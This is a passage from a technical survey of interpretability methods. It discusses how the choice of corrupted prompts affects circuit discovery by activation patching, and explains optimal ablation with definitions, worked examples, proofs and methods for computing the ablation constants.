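This is good news for researchers choosing between corruptions that remove the same fact. All four corruptions broke the match between the two copies and differed mainly in what else they disturbed. But some of the IOI corruptions remove the repetition and others preserve it, so we shouldn't expect them to recover the same circuit.

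Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, found a case where the choice of contrast prompts determined whether their method worked at all. To suppress unwanted behaviours in language models, they searched for connected features (learned directions in the residual stream) that were active more often on prompts showing the behaviour than on a set of contrast prompts. They then used those features to steer the model away from the behaviour. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, they kept the prompts showing the behaviour fixed and varied only the contrast prompts.

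| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Overlap with the original circuit | Reduction in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| | New draw from the same domain | 0.82 | 0.191 |
| | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 |
| | General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original set | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| | New draw from the same domain | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.000 |
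| | General web text | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Even unrelated text worked as the corrupted prompt for toxicity, although the resulting circuit overlapped little with the original. It didn't work at all for sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions. Ordinary text lacks that format, so the comparison couldn't separate sycophancy from the format.

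The new draw from the same domain also lost most of the effect, even though it shared the format. The reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The experiment used whole sets of prompts rather than pairs matched token by token, so it doesn't test the effect of token alignment. But in patching too, any difference between the prompts can affect the result, whether or not the researcher meant to study it.

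### The template is part of the contrast

A matched pair holds the template fixed, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold with different wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M. An agreement pair might contrast "The book on the table", which needs a singular verb, with "The books on the table", which needs a plural one.

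For each task, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 samples with various templates and found a separate circuit for each sample. In all cases, the circuits depended on the template. This was clearest for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and hardly any between circuits in different groups. Noise in finding circuits for single samples can't easily explain this, since it would have reduced the overlap within the groups as well. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because any task can be phrased in countless ways.

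Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They varied complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI or by making the sentence passive. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. IOI fared worse than average. Of its 21 pairs, both circuits worked in 3, only one in 14 and neither in 4.

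Even where neither circuit worked on the other version, the two still had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 where both did. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found near-zero overlap between their two groups of agreement templates. The studies differ in several ways. For example, Rai and colleagues averaged over 600 prompts per version, while Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each sample. Both studies give reason to doubt that results from one template hold for a task in general, but their findings differ on how much of the circuit changes.

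Averaging over many templates doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Circuits found on either task alone failed almost completely on the other, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. A single circuit can therefore score well on a mixed dataset even when it combines two separate mechanisms.

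### Generating corrupted prompts automatically

Writing matched prompts by hand is slow, and most datasets don't come with them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how their software library, CircuitKIT, can generate them. Three of its strategies are meant to change the correct answer:

- Entity swap finds a named person, place or similar entity and substitutes another of the same type.
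- Token swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech that also takes up one token.
- Role swap exchanges the subject and object of a sentence, reversing who does what to whom.

Two more strategies, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant sentence, leave the answer unchanged. They are meant for testing whether a circuit still works after a superficial change. Using them to find a circuit would be a mistake, because the original and corrupted prompts would have the same answer, so there would be no difference to explain by patching. The library warns the user or stops when this happens.

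The library also checks that both prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens. By default it discards pairs that don't, but it can add neutral tokens to the corrupted prompt instead. Before starting a compute-intensive search, a user can have it grade the dataset green, yellow or red. The grade depends on factors such as whether the answer is a single token, whether the model usually gets it right, and whether the two prompts produce a clear difference in logits. Optional checks compare the meaning of the two prompts and measure how much the corruption changes the model's behaviour.

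These checks can catch badly formed pairs, but they don't determine which information a pair removes. In the IOI sentence, an entity swap could change "Mary" to "Alice", which gives a new answer and keeps the repetition of "John". It could also change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the answer. Both pairs have matching lengths and different correct answers, yet patching with them would identify different heads. Matching token counts don't guarantee alignment either, as Li and Janson's reversed directions show.

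Seth and colleagues partly address this by testing a circuit with several corruptions. For each one, they divide the circuit's score by its score on the original data. The ratio should stay close to 1 if the circuit is robust. A low ratio after paraphrasing counts against the circuit, since the task hasn't changed. A low ratio after a swap that changes the answer is harder to interpret, because the circuit may be incomplete or the new corruption may remove information that the first one left in place. For users with no suitable prompt pairs, the library includes two search methods that need only the original prompts.

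### Is the choice too subjective?

The IOI example supports Li and Janson's objection that designing matched prompts is subjective. All four corruptions are reasonable ways to disrupt the task, but they would lead to different conclusions about which heads matter.

Other ablations involve a similar choice, but counterfactual-prompt patching makes it easier to see. An average over IOI sentences also keeps some information and removes the rest, but readers have to work out which from a description of the dataset. With a matched pair, they can compare the prompts directly. When "Carol" replaces the second "John", the repetition disappears while Mary and John are still in the sentence. A researcher can then make a claim that fits this contrast, such as "this head responds to whether a name repeats". A different result from a different corruption doesn't contradict that claim, because it tests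 a different contrast.

This defence is convincing for claims about a particular contrast. It is less convincing when researchers use patching to rank components by their importance to a task, because the ranking depends on a contrast that a phrase like "importance for IOI" omits. The defence also requires researchers to report their prompts precisely. From "random distinct names" alone, a reader can't tell whether the corrupted sentence still repeats a name.

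## Optimal ablation: the constant that minimises loss

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with one fixed value on every prompt in the task, and needs no corrupted prompt. The researcher chooses the value that keeps the predictions as close as possible to the full model's. Li and Janson, who presented the method at NeurIPS in 2024, arrived at it by asking how well the model could do on the task, at best, without the component.

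### The guiding question

Li and Janson draw four requirements from this question:

1. Performance means the expected loss on the task's prompts, with the full model's own predictions as the target.
2. Only the component's value changes. The rest of the model computes as before.
3. The replacement value contains no information about the prompt.
4. Among all replacements that contain no such information, the relevant one gives the lowest loss.

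The rest of the model stays unchanged because retraining could teach it to make up for the missing part, and the experiment would then measure a different model. Li and Janson want to know how much one trained network relies on one of its parts. They contrast this aim with much of the statistical work on variable importance, which studies how much a variable adds to the best possible predictor, a quantity that depends on the data.

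Optimal ablation differs from other ablations in that it uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. Suppose that two replacements both contain no information about the prompt, but one gives a loss of 1.2 and the other 0.5. The model achieved 0.5 without the information, so missing information can't account for the whole 1.2. Li and Janson conclude that the higher figure overstates the component's importance.

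### Total and partial ablation

The requirement that the replacement contain no information about the prompt has a precise form. In a total ablation, the ablated model is

$$M_{\setminus A}(X) = M_A(X, R), \qquad R \text{ independent of } X,$$

where $X$ is a random prompt from the task and $R$ is the replacement value. $R$ may be random or a constant, since a constant is independent of everything. In a partial ablation, $R$ may depend on $X$.

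| Method | Replacement on prompt $x$ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Total |
| Mean ablation | Average of $A$ over the task | Total |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ for an independent prompt $X'$ | Total |
| Optimal ablation | The constant $a^*$ | Total |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x)$ plus random noise | Partial |
| Counterfactual patching | $A(\pi(x))$ for the matched prompt $\pi(x)$ | Partial |
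| Template means | Average of $A$ over prompts with the template of $x$ | Partial |

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit with template means, which count as partial under the definition because they depend on the prompt's template.

Learning a replacement value doesn't guarantee total ablation. Li and Janson discuss two earlier methods for masking parts of a model or its input. De Cao and colleagues (2021) learned a separate replacement vector for each input, so the vector could encode the tokens it was meant to hide. Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2022) used one vector for a whole dataset, but an auxiliary model chose which components to mask by reading their values, so the final output still depended on those values.

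A constant, by contrast, literally removes the component. The residual stream is a sum, so fixing a head's output at a constant is the same as deleting the head and adding a fixed vector to the stream. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same fact to shrink networks. If the next layer computes $Wa + b$ and unit $j$ always outputs $c$, one can delete the unit and add $c$ times its column of $W$ to the bias $b$ without changing any output. Choosing the best constant therefore amounts to deleting the component and adjusting one bias to compensate.

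### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model's predictions. Deletion is the harm from losing information about $x$ that later layers use. Spoofing is the harm from inserting other information in its place. The new value may make the model treat $x$ like a different prompt $x'$. It may also contradict the information in other components, so that the model processes $x$ in a way it never processed any training prompt and later activations can become incoherent.

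Patching "Alice" into a head that carried "Mary" can do either. If no other part of the model carried the names, the model would answer "Alice", as it would on the other prompt. If other heads still carry "Mary" and "John", later layers receive a mixture of names that no ordinary sentence produces.

Li and Janson's two-input classifier shows the difference between deletion and the first form of spoofing. Hedging without the information in $A$ raises the loss by $\log 2$, while swapping in the other input's value makes the loss infinite. It is infinite only because the classifier is perfectly certain, but the contrast remains without that certainty. If the intact classifier gives the right label 99% probability, hedging raises the loss by about 0.64 and swapping raises it by about 4.50.

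A more common criticism of ablation is that it pushes activations out of distribution, into combinations that never occur in normal operation. Li and Janson consider this criticism too blunt for internal components. The other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every intervention produces such a combination. Many of these combinations do no harm, since later layers may respond to the old and new values in the same way. An intervention can also spoof while keeping activations in distribution. When the classifier receives the other input's value, its later layers are in the state they would normally be in for that input.

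Every total ablation removes all the information the component carried about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson treat deletion as equally complete in all of them. They therefore attribute any difference in loss between two total ablations to spoofing, which is why they look for the replacement with the lowest loss.

### The definition and a worked example

Optimal ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the constant

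$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss of the ablated prediction measured against the full model's. With the KL divergence as the loss, $L$ is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(X) \,\|\, M_A(X,a))$. To evaluate a candidate $a$, we run the model on the task's prompts with the component fixed at $a$ and average the divergence from the original predictions. The candidate with the lowest average is $a^*$, and that average is the optimal ablation loss gap, $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$. For an attention head, $a$ is a vector, and researchers search for it by gradient descent.

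*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, also includes optimal ablation but chooses the constants to minimise cross-entropy loss on the task dataset. This loss compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, so the ablated model's loss can be lower than the full model's. Because the choice of target is part of the definition, results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

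A small example shows how much the replacement value can matter. Suppose that a component $A$ is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, and that the model gives label 1 the probability

$$\sigma(A - 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-2)}}$$

and label 0 the rest. The model uses nothing else from the prompt. It gives label 1 a probability of 11.9% when $A$ is 0, and 99.97% when $A$ is 10.

If a constant replaces $A$, the model makes the same prediction for every prompt. The prediction with the lowest expected KL divergence is the average of the two original ones, 55.9%. Solving $\sigma(a - 2) = 0.559$ gives $a^* \approx 2.24$. The table compares this constant with other replacements. All losses are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

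| Replacement | Probability of label 1 | Loss when $A = 0$ | Loss when $A = 10$ | Average loss ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant, 2.24 | 55.9% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Zero | 11.9% | 0.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Mean, 5 | 95.3% | 2.33 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Constant 10 | 99.97% | 6.68 | 0.00 | 3.34 |
| Resample, 0 or 10 | 11.9% or 99.97% | 3.34 | 1.06 | 2.20 |

Zero is one of the component's two normal values here, so zero ablation makes the model treat every prompt as one where $A$ is 0. Mean ablation does even worse. The mean, 5, is halfway between the two values, but the model's predicted probability of label 1 crosses 50% at $A = 2$ and has already reached 95% at 5. Resampling inserts the wrong value half the time, which raises the loss most when it changes the predicted probability from 11.9% to 99.97%.

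None of these replacements carries information about the individual prompt, so by Li and Janson's reasoning any loss above 0.50 comes from spoofing. That excess is 0.56 with zero ablation, 0.68 with mean ablation and 1.70 with resampling.

### Why no total ablation gives a smaller gap

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap of any total ablation, on every task and for every component. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the component is fixed at $a$:

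$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

By definition, $a^*$ is where $g$ is smallest, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}} = g(a^*)$. Now take any total ablation, with a possibly random replacement $R$.

1. Consider only the runs in which $R$ happens to equal some particular value $a$. Since $R$ is independent of the prompt, these runs have the same mix of prompts as the whole task, and their expected loss is $g(a)$.
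2. Averaging over all the values that $R$ can take gives the full gap, $\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(R)]$.
3. For every $a$, $g(a)$ is at least $g(a^*)$, and an average can't be below the minimum of the numbers being averaged. Therefore $\Delta \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

In the sigmoid example, resampling uses the constant 0 half the time and the constant 10 the other half. Its gap of 2.20 is the average of the gaps for those two constants, 1.06 and 3.34. The gap for any random total ablation is likewise an average over constants, so it can't be smaller than the gap for the best constant.

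Step 1 of the argument holds only if the replacement is independent of the prompt. In counterfactual patching, the replacement comes from an edited version of the same prompt, so the runs that share a replacement value may contain an unusual mix of prompts, and their expected loss need not be $g(a)$. A partial ablation can therefore give a smaller gap than $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$. In the extreme case, replacing $A(x)$ with itself counts as a partial ablation and has a gap of zero.

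The result also holds when $A$ is a group of components, provided that their constants are optimised together. It is not guaranteed for constants that are fitted one at a time, each with the rest of the model intact, and then used together. *MIB* fits its constants this way, computing one for each component in advance and then using them all in the search for circuits.

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as the unique answer to their guiding question. The smallest gap is unique, but more than one constant can produce it. For the earlier component that outputs −1 or +1, where the rest of the network uses only the output's absolute value, both −1 and +1 are optimal constants with a gap of zero.

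### Is minimum loss what "removed" should mean?

The proof assumes that best achievable performance is the right standard, because Li and Janson built this into their question. Someone who wanted to know how the model behaves when a head produces a typical value, or a value from another prompt, would have reason to choose mean or resample ablation. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no fully precise definition of a component's importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is correct. They also rest their case on how useful the method is in practice. Li and Subramani list optimal ablation as one of several alternatives to zero.

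Even if we accept minimum loss as the standard, $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ can exceed the harm from deletion alone because some spoofing may remain. Every value the component could take may convey at least weak information to later layers. If the component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that is neutral between prompts.

The gap can also understate how much the model normally relies on the component, because a well-chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the task. Li and Janson raise this possibility for circuits but think it unlikely for sufficiently complex tasks, since a model that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting its capacity.

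Like mean ablation, optimal ablation preserves whatever the task's prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues regard this as an advantage of mean ablation, since it lets researchers study a specific language task without also removing, for example, general grammatical processing. But if a head produces the same output on every IOI sentence, the optimal constant can be that output, which gives a gap of zero even if the model would fail without it. A small gap therefore means that the component supplies little that distinguishes one prompt in the task from another.

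Li and Janson also describe the measurement as a test of the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task. A small gap is stronger evidence than a large one. If we find any constant that leaves the predictions almost unchanged, the model evidently doesn't need the component's variation, whether or not that constant is optimal. A large gap could mean that the model needs the information, that every constant spoofs the model to some degree, or that the search missed a better constant.

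### The gap and mutual information

In the sigmoid example, the optimal gap $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ equals the mutual information between the component's value $A$ and a label drawn at random according to the model's prediction, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Without knowing $A$, the label is almost a coin flip, with an uncertainty (entropy) of 0.69 nats. Knowing $A$ reduces the average uncertainty to 0.18 nats, a difference of 0.50 after rounding.

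To see why the two agree, let $P_X$ be the model's prediction on prompt $X$ and $\bar P$ the average of these predictions. For any fixed prediction $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X \,\|\, \bar P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, Q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $Q$. In this example it is the mutual information, because the prediction depends only on $A$. The second term is zero only when $Q = \bar P$, so the best constant produces the average prediction. For zero ablation, the two terms are 0.50 and 0.56, which add up to the 1.06 in the table.

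*Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) covers the general case for a family of loss functions that includes squared distance and KL divergence. It defines Bregman information as the smallest expected loss from representing a set of data points by a single constant. This is the variance for squared distance, and it can be the mutual information for KL divergence, as it is here.

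The gap matches the mutual information in the sigmoid example because of two features, and real models may lack both. The first is that some value of $a$ produces exactly the average prediction. Suppose instead that there are three labels with logits $0$, $a - 2.5$ and $2a - 10$, and that $A$ is again 0 or 10. The model gives 92% probability to the first label when $A$ is 0 and to the third when $A$ is 10. A good hedge would split most of the probability between these two labels, but no constant produces that split. The best constant, $a = 5$, puts 86% on the middle label, to which the full model gives little probability. The optimal gap is 2.19, although the mutual information is only 0.64, and the difference is due to spoofing that no constant can avoid.

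The other is that the prediction depends only on $A$. Suppose that $A$ and a second component $B$ are independent coin flips, and the correct label is 1 when they differ. The mutual information between $A$ and the label is then zero. But without $A$, the best a model can do is assign 50% probability to each label, so if the full model always assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the gap is at least $\log 2$.

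Redundancy has the opposite effect. Let $A$ and $B$ always be equal, both −2 or both +2, and let the model output $\sigma(A + B)$. The mutual information between $A$ and the predicted label is about 0.60. But if we fix $A$ at its optimal constant, 0, the model still gets the direction right from $B$ and only becomes less confident, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is about 0.07. $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ measures how much the predictions depend on a component's variation while all the others stay in place. Transformer components carry heavily overlapping information, so we can't read $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ as the amount of information in a component.

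### When the optimal constant is the mean

Mean ablation is a special case of optimal ablation under three conditions: the loss is squared error, the rest of the model is linear in the component, and the linear map is independent of the component's value. Write the ablated model's output as

$$M_A(x, a) = W(x)\,a + b(x),$$

so that the error from using $a$ instead of $A(x)$ is $W(x)(a - A(x))$. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $A(X)$. If $W(X)$ is independent of $A(X)$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

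$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(X)(a - \mu)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|W(X)(A(X) - \mu)\|^2 .$$

Only the first part depends on $a$, and setting $a = \mu$ makes it zero.

Without the independence condition, the best constant can differ from the mean. Suppose that $A$ is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and that the model multiplies the component's value by 1 on prompts where $A$ is 0 and by 3 on prompts where $A$ is 10. The model is still linear in $a$ on every prompt, but squared errors count nine times as much when $A$ is 10, so the best constant is 9 rather than the mean of 5. In a transformer, the component's output and the computation that follows both depend on the prompt, so the condition can fail even where linearity holds.

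Asiaee derives an approximate formula that shows how the best constant departs from the mean for other losses. For each prompt $s$, let $g_s$ be the slope of the loss at the component's actual value $A_s$, and $h_s$ its curvature, which measures how fast the loss rises as the value moves away. If the curvatures add up to a positive number, the constant that minimises a second-order approximation of the loss is

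$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

If the target is the full model's predictions, the loss is at its minimum of zero when the component has its own value, so every $g_s$ is zero. The formula then reduces to a mean that gives more weight to prompts whose predictions are more sensitive to the component. If all the curvatures are equal, this is the ordinary mean.

But the approximation only holds for small changes. In the sigmoid example, the curvature is about 0.105 when $A$ is 0 and only 0.0003 when $A$ is 10, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The formula therefore gives a constant of 0.03, far from the true optimum of 2.24, and a gap of 1.05, hardly better than zero ablation. It gives almost no weight to errors on prompts where $A$ is 10, because it ignores the steep part of the curve between 10 and 0. Asiaee uses the formula as a quick score for deciding which units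 to prune and describes its assumptions as local. A direct search is safer for measuring importance, where the replacement may be far from the original value.

### Several constants and subspaces

Replacing a component's output with a single constant tests whether variation in that output matters at all. In an appendix, Li and Janson describe extensions that test which aspects of the variation matter.

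Suppose that a head's output is a vector, and a researcher believes that all its relevant information lies in a subspace $W$, such as a single direction. The researcher can keep the part of the output within $W$ and replace the rest with an optimal constant:

$$A(x) \;\to\; P_W A(x) + a^*, \qquad a^* \in W^\perp ,$$

where $P_W$ projects onto $W$ and $W^\perp$ contains the directions perpendicular to it. If the predictions barely change, the model doesn't need the variation outside $W$. Li and Janson note that this adds nothing fundamentally new, since we could treat the two parts of the vector as separate components and ablate only one of them.

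A different hypothesis is that every value of $A$ has an adequate substitute in $W$. To test it, the researcher searches for the best vector in $W$ separately for each prompt. This takes a lot of computation, so Li and Janson suggest training a function to produce the vectors and checking its error with individual searches on a few prompts. Because the search directly tries to match the full model's prediction, it may find vectors that have little relation to what the component wrote in $W$. Success shows that later layers can use information in $W$ to make the prediction, but not that the component normally writes that information there.

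Li and Janson also replace the single constant with a small set of constants, $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and use whichever works best on each prompt. Measured against the full model's predictions, the gap becomes

$$\Delta_{k\text{-opt}} = \min_{a_1, \dots, a_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \min_{j}\; L\big(M_A(X, a_j),\, M(X)\big).$$

The paper's formula uses the label $Y$ in place of $M(X)$, which would score the result against the correct answers. If the gap is near zero for a small $k$, a few prototype values can replace all of the component's outputs. This would be consistent with a component that sorts prompts into a few classes. In the sigmoid example, the gap is 0.50 with one constant and zero with the two constants 0 and 10.

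The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which represents each data point by the nearest of $k$ centres. Banerjee and colleagues showed that k-means and clustering methods based on information theory belong to one family and differ in their measure of distance. For a component, the "distance" is the change in the model's prediction, so two very different activations can share a prototype if they affect later layers in the same way.

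With more than one constant, the method is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the prompt. With two constants, that choice can carry up to one bit of information about each prompt. To support the claim that the component performs a classification, a researcher should also check that the component's original value determines which constant works best. Otherwise, two prompts with the same value of $A$ could be assigned different constants, and the apparent classes would come from the search rather than the component.

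## Computing the constants

For a transformer, no formula gives the optimal constant $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. The search returns an approximation, $\hat a$, whose expected loss $g(\hat a)$ can't be lower than the minimum $g(a^*)$. A poor search therefore makes a component look more important than it is.

### Training one constant

Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent on small batches of prompts:

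1. Average the component's output over the task, and set $\hat a$ to this mean.
2. Draw a batch of prompts. Run the full model on them, then run it again with the component fixed at $\hat a$, and average the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.
3. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to $\hat a$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Move $\hat a$ a small step the opposite way, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
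4. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops falling.
5. Measure the gap on prompts that played no part in the training.

In the earlier example, where $A$ is 0 or 10 and the model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(A-2)$, the gradient is $\sigma(\hat a - 2) - 0.559$, the ablated model's probability of label 1 minus the full model's average. At the mean, 5, the gradient is 0.39, so the first step lowers the constant. The gradient is zero at the optimum, 2.24.

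Starting at the mean can also fail. This happens with the earlier component that outputs −1 or +1 if the rest of the network uses the output's square instead of its absolute value. The square has zero slope at the mean, 0, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves.

Step 5 guards against constants that fit peculiarities of the training prompts. In an experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson trained their constant on 60% of the prompts and measured its effect on the other 40%. For tasks built from templates, such as IOI and Greater-Than, a researcher can generate new prompts instead.

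### Positions, padding and the head's output space

A component produces a separate output at every token position, so a researcher must choose between one constant per position and a single constant shared by all positions. Both choices are total ablations, but they can give different gaps.

When Li and Janson ablated single components on IOI, they trained a constant for each position. IOI prompts differ in length, and only a few reach the last positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, an average over the dataset could be just that prompt's activation, which would identify the prompt. They therefore used one shared constant for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

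For circuits, Li and Janson used a single constant at all positions. They initialized it to the mean over positions after the ninth, since the earliest positions can have unusual activations. Sharing one constant is stricter than using a separate constant for each position. It is the special case where the separate constants are equal, so its smallest possible gap is at least as large. Since their Greater-Than prompts share one template, a head might always write one vector at the start year and another at the final token, a pattern that only separate constants can preserve. A shared constant also suits ordinary text, where the tenth token has no fixed role. Li and Janson consider this a crucial advantage over patching and resampling, which insert values position by position.

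Both versions leave component outputs at the first position unchanged. Every prompt begins with the same padding token, so a component's output there is identical on every prompt and contains no information about any of them. Attention heads may attend to this token when no other token gives a strong signal, so overwriting the output could disrupt the model without removing relevant information.

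For attention heads, the constant must also be restricted to the dimensions that the head can write to. In GPT-2 small, a head computes a vector of 64 numbers, which an output matrix $W_O$ converts into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The head can therefore write to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. A constant of 768 free numbers could write to the others too, and so adjust the model in ways the head couldn't. Li and Janson instead replace the 64 numbers before $W_O$, which also cuts the number of values to train by a factor of 12. This restriction doesn't affect mean ablation or patching, because their replacement values come from the head's own outputs.

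### Several components at once

The best constant for one component depends on what happens to the others. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are always equal, both 0 or both 10, and that the model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(A + B - 2)$. If only $A$ is ablated, its best constant is almost exactly 0, because the prediction then stays right when $B$ is 0, and the probability of label 1 is still above 99.9% when $B$ is 10. By symmetry, the same is true of $B$ if only $B$ is ablated.

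If we use both constants together, the model gives label 1 a probability of 12% on every prompt, and the gap is 1.06. Training the two constants jointly can produce any pair that adds up to about 2.24, and the gap is then 0.50. More than half of the 1.06 gap therefore comes from using separate constants that suited a different experiment.

In a circuit, ablation can apply to some of a component's outgoing edges while the rest carry its real output. One could train a different constant for each ablated edge without giving later components any information about the prompt. Li and Janson preferred one constant per node, sent along all of its ablated edges. In GPT-2 small, this means training 19,200 numbers for the heads, the MLP layers and the input embedding, while constants for all 32,491 edges would require about 4.1 million. The extra values might increase the model's computing capacity,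 since every component would get a separate correction to each of its inputs. Using one constant per node also keeps the definitions consistent, because ablating all of a node's outgoing edges is then the same as ablating the node.

Zhang and colleagues made the same choices when they applied optimal ablation to circuits that other methods had found. They trained all of a circuit's constants jointly on the KL divergence from the full model. Each component had one constant, shared across all positions and all later components. For attention heads, they fitted the constants before $W_O$.

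### Why the usual circuit searches don't fit

Joint training makes it hard to use optimal ablation in a search for circuits, because every candidate circuit has its own best constants. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and ablates one edge at a time, leaving the edge out if the loss rises by less than a set threshold. Each trial takes only a new evaluation of the model with zero, mean or counterfactual values, but would also need new training with optimal constants. Li and Janson used 10,000 batches to evaluate a finished circuit. At 10,000 batches per trial, going through GPT-2 small's edges once would take about 325 million batches.

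Edge attribution patching (Syed et al., 2023) avoids separate trials by using gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if each edge were ablated on its own. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. But the estimate requires a replacement value in advance, and the best value for ablating one edge may be a poor one when thousands of others are ablated too.

Li and Janson therefore ran both algorithms with counterfactual patching and trained optimal constants only for the resulting circuits. This allows a comparison of the finished circuits, but the searches optimised for counterfactual patching rather than optimal ablation.

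### Uniform gradient sampling

To search for a circuit and its constants together, Li and Janson developed uniform gradient sampling. Each edge $k$ has a probability $\theta_k$ of belonging to the circuit, which starts at about 73%. On each run, the algorithm draws a mixing coefficient $\alpha_k$ for every edge. If the edge comes from node $j$, the receiving component gets

$$\alpha_k A_j(x) + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\hat a_j .$$

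A coefficient of 1 keeps the edge, 0 ablates it completely, and anything between mixes the real output with the constant. The probability of drawing a mixture is $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$, taken equally from the other two outcomes:

| Keep-probability $\theta_k$ | Edge kept ($\alpha_k = 1$) | Edge mixed ($0 < \alpha_k < 1$) | Edge ablated ($\alpha_k = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
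| 73% (start) | 63.3% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| 95% | 92.6% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

The mixtures allow the algorithm to estimate what each edge contributes. For a mixed edge, it draws $\alpha_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to $\alpha_k$. If everything else stays fixed, the average slope over this range is exactly the difference between keeping and ablating the edge:

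$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\, d\alpha_k = L(\alpha_k = 1) - L(\alpha_k = 0) .$$

The slope at $\alpha_k = 1$ alone could be misleading, for example if the loss is flat near the component's real value and steep further away. Sampling the whole range avoids this problem.

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all mixed edges at once, so the algorithm doesn't have to test them separately. It then adjusts the probabilities and constants together:

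1. Take five prompts and draw 12 sets of coefficients for each, making a batch of 60 runs.
2. Set to zero the coefficient of any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the full model, and average each edge's slope over the runs in which it was mixed.
4. Raise $\theta_k$ if keeping the edge reduces the loss by more than a penalty for circuit size, and lower it otherwise. The penalty is up to 50% higher for edges attached to nodes that have few other edges in the circuit.
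5. In the same step, move the constants in the direction that lowers the loss.

After training, the circuit consists of the edges with $\theta_k$ above 0.5. Nearly all the probabilities have moved close to 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff matters little. HardConcrete sampling, an older pruning method that Li and Janson adapted for comparison, can also train the constants during the search, but it left many edges undecided after 10,000 batches.

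The averaging argument is exact for one mixed edge at a time. In practice, many edges are mixed at once, and each can affect the slopes of the others. Li and Janson assume that this interference is small if the set of mixed edges is small. About 6,400 of GPT-2 small's edges are mixed in an average run at the starting probabilities, and this number falls as the probabilities settle, so the assumption is weakest early in the search.

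The algorithm blocks the constant's gradient along every edge that still carries some of the real output, so the constants are trained only on edges with $\alpha_k = 0$. On a mixed edge, gradient descent would optimize the constant for use in combination with the real output, and this constant may be a bad replacement by itself. In the example with $A$ equal to 0 or 10, the best constant for an equal mixture is about 0.6. Used alone, it gives a gap of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the optimal constant of 2.24.

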